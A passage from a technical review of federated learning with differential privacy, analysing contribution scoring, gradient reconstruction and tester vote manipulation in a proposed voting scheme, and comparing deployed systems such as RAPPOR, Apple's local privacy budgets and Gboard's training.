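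The first defence fails if the server also receives totals for smaller groups. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, deliberately created such groups in federations of 15 parties that all took part in every round. Each party belonged to several groups, and secure summation revealed only each group's total. The server scored the parties by comparing groups within a round and between neighbouring rounds. The table gives the rank correlation between these scores and the parties' true order by label quality. It also includes Leave-One-Out, which needs individual updates.

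| Data | Group comparisons | Leave-One-Out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The non-IID results are hard to interpret because Xhemrishi and colleagues based the true order only on how many of each party's labels they had corrupted. A party with some wrong labels but rare images may be more useful than one with perfect labels and common images, and a good measure of contribution could rank it higher.

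The groups also helped identify attackers. When five of the 15 parties trained on shifted labels, the F1 score for detecting them was 0.98 on IID CIFAR-10, 0.84 on non-IID CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on skin lesions. With only one attacker, the score on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 0.72 and varied widely between runs. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that Everybody-Else, in which no party scores itself, also detected misbehaviour well, with results close to those of a Shapley-value benchmark.

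These methods are useful if the parties have agreed to a quality check, but they are attacks if the parties expect secure summation to keep their data quality secret. Nobody can calculate one party's update from the groups in a single round, but Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that combining different groupings from neighbouring rounds could expose it late in training, when updates change little.

### Reconstructing images from updates

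LIA can't hide its updates with secure summation because testers have to judge each one separately. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, tested what an observer who knew the model could recover from a single gradient. They used a small network and images of handwritten digits. Without noise, the attack produced a recognizable copy of the training image. With DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, it produced only noise. They give ε = 8 as the representative setting for this result and do not report separately whether the attack failed at ε = 25 and ε = 50.

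They measured the loss of accuracy on a different task, which was to tell photographs of hot dogs from photographs of other food:

| Network | No noise | ε = 25 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, last layer only | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| ResNet-50, last layer only | 88.6% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Small network, all layers | 58.4% | 59.8% | 56.2% |

The DINOv2 result is the most relevant to LIA, which also trains only the last layer of a Vision Transformer. DINOv2 lost less than one percentage point at ε = 8. But the researchers trained each model on one central dataset, whereas each LIA contributor has 100 examples and a much smaller ε.

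A failed reconstruction is also limited evidence of privacy. At ε = 8, an observer who initially considers two datasets equally likely could in principle become 99.97% sure of the right one. An attacker who already has a few candidate images only needs to find the one that best fits the gradient, which is much easier than reconstructing an image from scratch. The attack in the study often failed even without noise, so Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues chose starting weights for which it worked.

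Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested PDP-SGD, which its designers had presented as a form of differential privacy. It made the models slightly more accurate, but the attack recovered the image as well as without protection. They see this as a gap between a formal guarantee and real protection. However, the version they describe adds a penalty to the loss but no random noise to the gradient. Without noise, two different images would produce two different gradients with certainty, which no finite ε allows. The result is therefore better evidence that PDP-SGD lacks a formal guarantee than that a valid guarantee failed to protect the image.

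Sending only the last layer doesn't solve the problem either. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the last layer's gradient often reveals a training example's label. Averaging over 100 examples makes labels harder to infer, but only noise guarantees privacy.

### Testers who leave out the noise

Rokvic and colleagues want LIA to filter out malicious data, but they assume that every party follows the protocol. A party that submits malicious data has no obvious reason to vote honestly.

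At a reported ε of 1, p is 0.755, so an honest vote moves the expected tally by 1 − p = 0.245. A tester who always sends −1 without randomizing moves it by 1, as much as four honest testers. If a share f of the testers does this and all the others favour the update, the expected tally is zero when

0.245 · (1 − f) = f,

which gives f ≈ 20%. Without noise, the dishonest testers would need 50%. They need even fewer if the honest testers disagree:

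| Reported ε | Honest testers all agree | They split 75 to 25 | They split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 32% | 19% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 6% | 2% |

In the LIA simulations, 30 of the 100 parties submitted bad data but apparently voted honestly. If they instead skipped the noise and voted for one another and against everyone else, while the honest testers all judged correctly, an honest contributor would have an expected total of −13 and a bad one +12. The k-means threshold would fall near zero, so the coordinator would reject more than 90% of the honest contributors and accept more than 90% of the bad ones.

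If the same 30 parties lied about their votes but still randomized them, the expected totals would be about +10 for honest contributors and −10 for bad ones. The coordinator would misjudge about 15% of contributors, so most of the harm in the first case comes from skipping the noise.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, show that this weakness isn't specific to randomized response. If m of n users lie about a yes-or-no answer but follow the protocol, they can change the estimated share of "yes" answers by at most about m/n. If they can send any message they like, the effect grows by a factor of

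(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

where ε is the true privacy loss of each report. At a per-vote ε of 0.5, the factor is 4.1, which matches the 1/0.245 in LIA.

They prove that every non-interactive local protocol for yes-or-no data has a weakness of this order. A better counting method can't remove it, because the manipulated reports look like honest reports from people with different data. The theorem requires at least 931 users, of whom at most an eighth are dishonest, so it doesn't strictly cover a federation of 100. The calculation for LIA's own votes, however, applies to a federation of any size.

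Dishonest users can do more damage when voters choose from d options instead of two. Under the best protocols, they can distort the overall distribution on the order of √d/ε times as much as they could by only lying about their choices. A simple protocol that sends a randomized bit for every option increases the possible distortion by another factor of about √d, or 10 for 100 options. A federation that asked testers to name the best contributor would therefore have to choose its protocol carefully.

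Stronger privacy makes manipulation easier. If each tester divides a total ε of 1 equally among 99 votes, an honest vote moves the expected tally by only about 0.005. One dishonest tester then has about twice as much influence as 98 honest testers combined, even if those 98 all agree.

LIA lets testers choose their own p, which gives them another way to cheat if the coordinator rescales the reports to give everyone equal influence. A tester could claim to use a reported ε of 0.5, send its vote without noise, and have the coordinator count it as 8 votes. Eleven such testers could cancel 88 honest ones. Claiming even stronger privacy would give each of them more weight, so the coordinator would need to set a limit.

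The coordinator can easily detect some manipulation by comparing testers' reports. At a reported ε of 1, two honest testers with identical true votes send the same report only 53% of the time, so a group that skips the noise on every vote would stand out by sending identical reports on almost 100 contributors. But if 20 testers follow the protocol for everyone except one rival, each of their votes against that rival looks normal. Secure summation or shuffling would also prevent the comparison, because they hide individual reports from the coordinator.

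### Making testers follow the protocol

The most direct defense is to verify the randomization. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, which provides evidence that a device is running the approved program, and point to earlier cryptographic protocols that force users to draw noise from the correct distribution. The tester and the coordinator could generate the coin flips together, so that the tester cannot choose them and the coordinator cannot see them. The tester would then prove that it had applied them.

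This would give every vote the same influence, and the share of voters needed to cancel a unanimous majority would rise back to 50%. But a tester could still correctly randomize a false vote, and attestation cannot show that the tester's data are genuine.

Cheu and colleagues also recommend secure computation and shuffling, which need less noise for the same privacy. If the parties add noise only to the total, a dishonest vote counts no more than an honest one, provided the protocol rejects values other than +1 and −1 and makes each party add its proper share of noise. Shuffling helps to the extent that it lets testers randomize their votes less. In LIA, increasing the reported ε from 1 to 2 raises the share of dishonest testers needed for an attack from 20% to 32%.

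A coordinator could also give more weight to testers with a good record. Rokvic and colleagues suggest using the votes to assess contributors' reputations, but do not propose weighting testers by reputation. Because of the noise, the coordinator would need many votes to learn such weights. When all honest testers agree and the reported ε is 1, an honest tester's report matches the correct verdict 62% of the time, compared with 38% for the report of a tester that always lies but still randomizes. Over 99 votes, chance moves these rates by about 5 percentage points, so a persistent liar would be easy to find. But a tester that lies only about one rival would keep a good reputation, and an honest children's hospital could lose influence because its patients differ from everyone else's.

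Paying testers for truthful reports is difficult for a similar reason, since the coordinator doesn't know the truth. Peer prediction pays a tester when its report matches that of another randomly chosen tester. At a reported ε of 1, with honest testers who agree, a truthful report matches 53% of the time and a false one 47%. If a match pays $1, a truthful report earns on average only 6 cents more than a false one. A tester who tells the truth without adding noise matches 62% of the time, so the payment also encourages testers to give up their privacy and gain extra influence. Testers could also agree to send +1 every time and collect the full amount. The coordinator can discourage this by subtracting the rate at which their reports match on different contributors.

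Paying contributors also requires a stable score. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) compared two scoring methods under different rules for combining updates. The method that compares gradient directions consistently gave the attacker the lowest score. The other, which measures how much each party improves the model, was highly sensitive to the rule. LIA's testers judge an update before the coordinator combines it with others, so the rule can't affect their votes in that round.

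Neither kind of payment deters a party that gains more from voting dishonestly than it would lose in payments. For example, a company that expects to profit from keeping a competitor out of the federation will vote against that competitor even if an honest vote would earn a slightly larger payment.

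## Deployed systems that use the same mechanisms

No company or institution appears to have published an account of a deployed system in which parties vote privately on one another's updates. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* (Ted) describes more than 20 projects with published privacy parameters, and none of them uses such a vote, though the list is probably incomplete. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions existing federations of institutions, with systems that train on hospitals' medical records and on banks' payment data, but it doesn't describe any voting.

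The separate parts of LIA have been used much more than the full method. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all collected statistics with noise added on each user's device, and Google trains keyboard models with clipping and noise. These systems use data from thousands to millions of devices.

### RAPPOR in Chrome

Google's *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (2014) introduced RAPPOR to the public as a way to improve security and find bugs. One early use was to detect malicious software that changes browser settings. About 14 million Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics reported their homepage each day. The privacy parameter ε was 0.53 for one report and at most about 2 for any number of reports on the same homepage.

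At this noise level, Erlingsson and colleagues could detect a homepage only if more than 0.1% of respondents, or about 14,000 people, had it. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses met this threshold, but together they accounted for about 85% of the total. The researchers found 31 unexpected domains, some of which malicious software may have set as homepages.

Rarer values require far more reports. With the two-coin survey's ε of ln 3, detecting a value that 1% of people share takes about a million reports, and one that 0.1% share takes 100 million. The test on 10,133 Windows computers identified only ten program names, and nine of them were standard Windows programs that should run on almost every machine.

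Google's engineers eventually used RAPPOR for hundreds of purposes and processed up to billions of reports a day. But *Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that developers failed to get useful signals in a substantial fraction of cases. It attributes these failures to the noise and the difficulty of setting up a collection and interpreting its results. Among a billion reports, the analysis could miss a value that appeared in a million of them. Engineers also couldn't examine individual reports to find out why a result looked odd. A coordinator in LIA has the same difficulty when a contributor gets a surprisingly low total.

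In the proposed replacement, an intermediary shuffles the reports in large batches. It can also divide them into groups, which makes the remaining noise less of a problem. For example, finding which of 1,000 programs use which of 100 system functions would take about a trillion RAPPOR reports. If analysts could study each function separately, they would need only 100 million reports per function, or 10 billion in all. But the grouping reveals which function a person's program used, so the intermediary has to hide the exact size of each group and withhold small ones.

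Mironov, in *Differential Privacy in the Industry*, dates RAPPOR's use in Chrome to 2014–2019 and names two main challenges, error that grows with √N and the loss of privacy over time. Neither Mironov nor Bittau and colleagues say that these problems caused its retirement. Kochi (2018), in *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, documents a small part of the removal, in which RAPPOR collection ended for two web features because Chrome had started using another metrics system, UKM, for them. The forum post *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium* reports searching for an official explanation of the wider removal and finding none.

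### Apple's daily privacy budget

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use local differential privacy to learn, among other things, which emoji and new words people type. It did not publish its ε values at first, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software. The code used a biased coin with a probability of 1/(e^ε + 1). A LIA tester with the same per-vote ε sends the wrong vote with the same probability.

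Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, but a device could send several reports a day, and its allowance grew again every day. For the four uses that Apple first announced, the settings allowed a total ε of 16 per day. One of these uses did not yet work on Macs, so the actual total there was 6. Phones with iOS 10 had slightly different settings and a total of 14.

Unused allowance also carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then type 20 in one day, in ten languages, and the device would report ten of them that day and ten the next. The total had no lifetime limit. At ε = 14 per day, simple addition gives ε = 420 after 30 days.

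According to Wired, Apple disputed the ε values and objected to adding them up across different kinds of data. It said it did not combine those kinds of data or build profiles of individuals, and discarded identifying details such as IP addresses. Korolova, who had also helped design RAPPOR, replied that differential privacy is meant to hold however the company behaves.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, illustrated the risk for Wired with a medical condition that affects one person in a million. With an ε of 14, a single day's report could multiply the odds that a user has the condition by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, making them roughly even. A second day's report would make the condition almost certain. This example assumes that the whole daily ε goes to one fact. In the Mac version that Tang and colleagues examined, health data had a separate allowance of two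 reports a week with an ε of 1 each. At that rate, reaching even odds would take about seven weeks.

Apple's objection is partly reasonable for emoji and health data, which may be largely unrelated. It would not apply to a LIA tester, whose 99 votes all depend on the same test records. Discarding the testers' names would help only if the coordinator could not link the votes in some other way.

Apple has since published its settings. Its *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 per report for keyboard suggestions and for Lookup Hints (search suggestions), with at most two reports a day for each feature, for a daily total of up to 8 per feature. The earlier software used a lower ε of 1 or 2 per report. Ted gives a daily total of 16 for keyboard suggestions, perhaps from a different version of the settings. Apple's *Learning with privacy at scale* adds that the server discards any link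 between records from the same person. It is unclear whether the study prompted these publications.

Repeated reports remained a concern. In *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*, Brogan reports that researchers at Imperial College London showed how someone could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leaning from data collected under Apple's scheme.

Microsoft measures how much time Windows users spend in particular apps, adding noise to the data on each user's device. Ted lists an ε of 1.672 for each user and six-hour period. If every period used fresh noise, each user's total ε would be about 6.7 per day.

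### Clipping and noise in Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, uses federated learning to train models that predict the next word. Unlike LIA, it adds noise to the combined contributions of many devices. Its training method, DP-FTRL, also correlates the noise between rounds so that some of it cancels out.

Ted reports ε values from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. The text gives δ = 10⁻⁵, but a chart's caption gives δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The accompanying ρ values fit 10⁻⁵ better, but that is a weak choice for a system with millions of users, because δ should be far below 1 divided by the number of users. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) gives ε = 4.79 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the English model.

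The privacy accounting depends on how many rounds one device joins, so the guarantee is client-level. One run for a Japanese model used 6,500 devices in each of 3,000 rounds. Of the 35.5 million devices available at some point during the run's 38 days, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it.

Not all of Google's federated models have such low ε values. Ted also lists an Android text selection model, for which Google reported an ε "in the hundreds". It used distributed noise so that users didn't have to trust the server as fully. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that distributed noise can lead to a higher ε even for a company with very many users.

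### Training that outsiders can check

Google's older system asked users to trust that its servers added the noise correctly. In October 2026, Google Research announced a new system that allows outsiders to check this. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide a program's data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. It works as follows:

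1. Google publishes the training program and the rules for using the data in a public log.
2. Each device checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads them with those rules attached.
3. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to the approved program.
4. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the protected results.

This changes what federated learning means in practice, because the training data now leave the device, although only in encrypted form. It also gives Google more control over when each device's data enter the training. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds, with the same privacy guarantee of ρ = 0.232:

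| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one device's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise, as a multiple of the clipping limit | 9.54 | 5.16 |

For the Japanese model, the new system collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of them.

Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values convert to an ε of about 4.7 and 8.3, respectively. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

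If a program crashes after releasing a noisy result, rerunning it could produce a second result with fresh noise, and an observer could average the two to reduce the noise, as with repeated votes. The system's key service prevents this by letting the program restart only from a point after its latest release.

The guarantee still depends on the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations. The models were also small, with at most 10 million parameters.

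### Testing models on private data

A test on users' own data, such as Google's comparison of the two English models, is the closest common equivalent of a LIA vote. Daly and colleagues give no ε for the typing measurements in that comparison, and the published ρ covers only the training.

According to Ted, LinkedIn uses differential privacy, with an ε of 4.5 per user, in a system that estimates users' race and ethnicity to help measure bias in its AI features. LinkedIn already holds the data and adds the noise centrally.

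LinkedIn also has a service that answers marketers' questions about its users. Each answer has an ε of only 0.15, but the monthly cap for each analyst is 34.9. An analyst who repeats a question on the same day gets the same noisy answer, so they can't average out the noise. LIA could adopt both rules for its votes.

### From millions of devices to a hundred institutions

These results are hard to apply to peer voting mainly because it has far fewer participants. With the noise of the two-coin survey, an estimate from 14 million people has a standard deviation of about 3,200 people, or 0.02% of them. For 99 testers, it is about 9, or 9% of them. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, classed metrics with fewer than 500,000 reports a day as "low frequency" and gave them special noise settings.

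A vote is an easier problem than most of those RAPPOR was used for. The coordinator only needs to learn which of two known answers is more common, whereas RAPPOR searched for rare values among thousands of candidates. A hundred testers can therefore be enough if nearly all of them agree. RAPPOR's disappointing results are more relevant to close votes.

The Gboard results are even harder to transfer to a small federation of hospitals. Gboard's new system used each device's data in at most 3 of 5,000 rounds, but a hospital would probably take part in every round. Suppose 100 hospitals train for 100 rounds with the same total ρ of 0.232 and independent noise in each round. If removing one hospital changes the sum of the clipped updates by at most C, the sum needs noise of about 15C per coordinate, or 0.15C after averaging over the hospitals. Google's noise of 5.16C, averaged over 6,500 devices,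 is about 0.0008C. In LIA, testers judge each update separately, so averaging would not reduce the 15C of noise in the updates they see.

Institutions have some advantages because there are few enough of them to sign contracts, inspect one another's software and install special hardware. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, an Intel system designed to let a server check which code each party ran before accepting its update. A similar check could stop LIA's testers from leaving out the noise.

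A federation could also run the whole vote in trusted hardware. The parties would upload encrypted updates and test records, and an approved program would test the updates and release only the noisy totals. Testers would never see the updates, so contributors would no longer need to add noise to protect against testers. Daly and colleagues say their system can run evaluation programs, but they don't report using it for votes.

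Even then, the totals would need noise, which could reverse some votes in a federation of about 100. Hospitals would also have to be willing, and legally able, to upload encrypted patient records. Mistakes would matter more than in Chrome, where a missed homepage only left a gap in Google's statistics. A wrong vote result may exclude a hospital and all of its patients' data from the federation.
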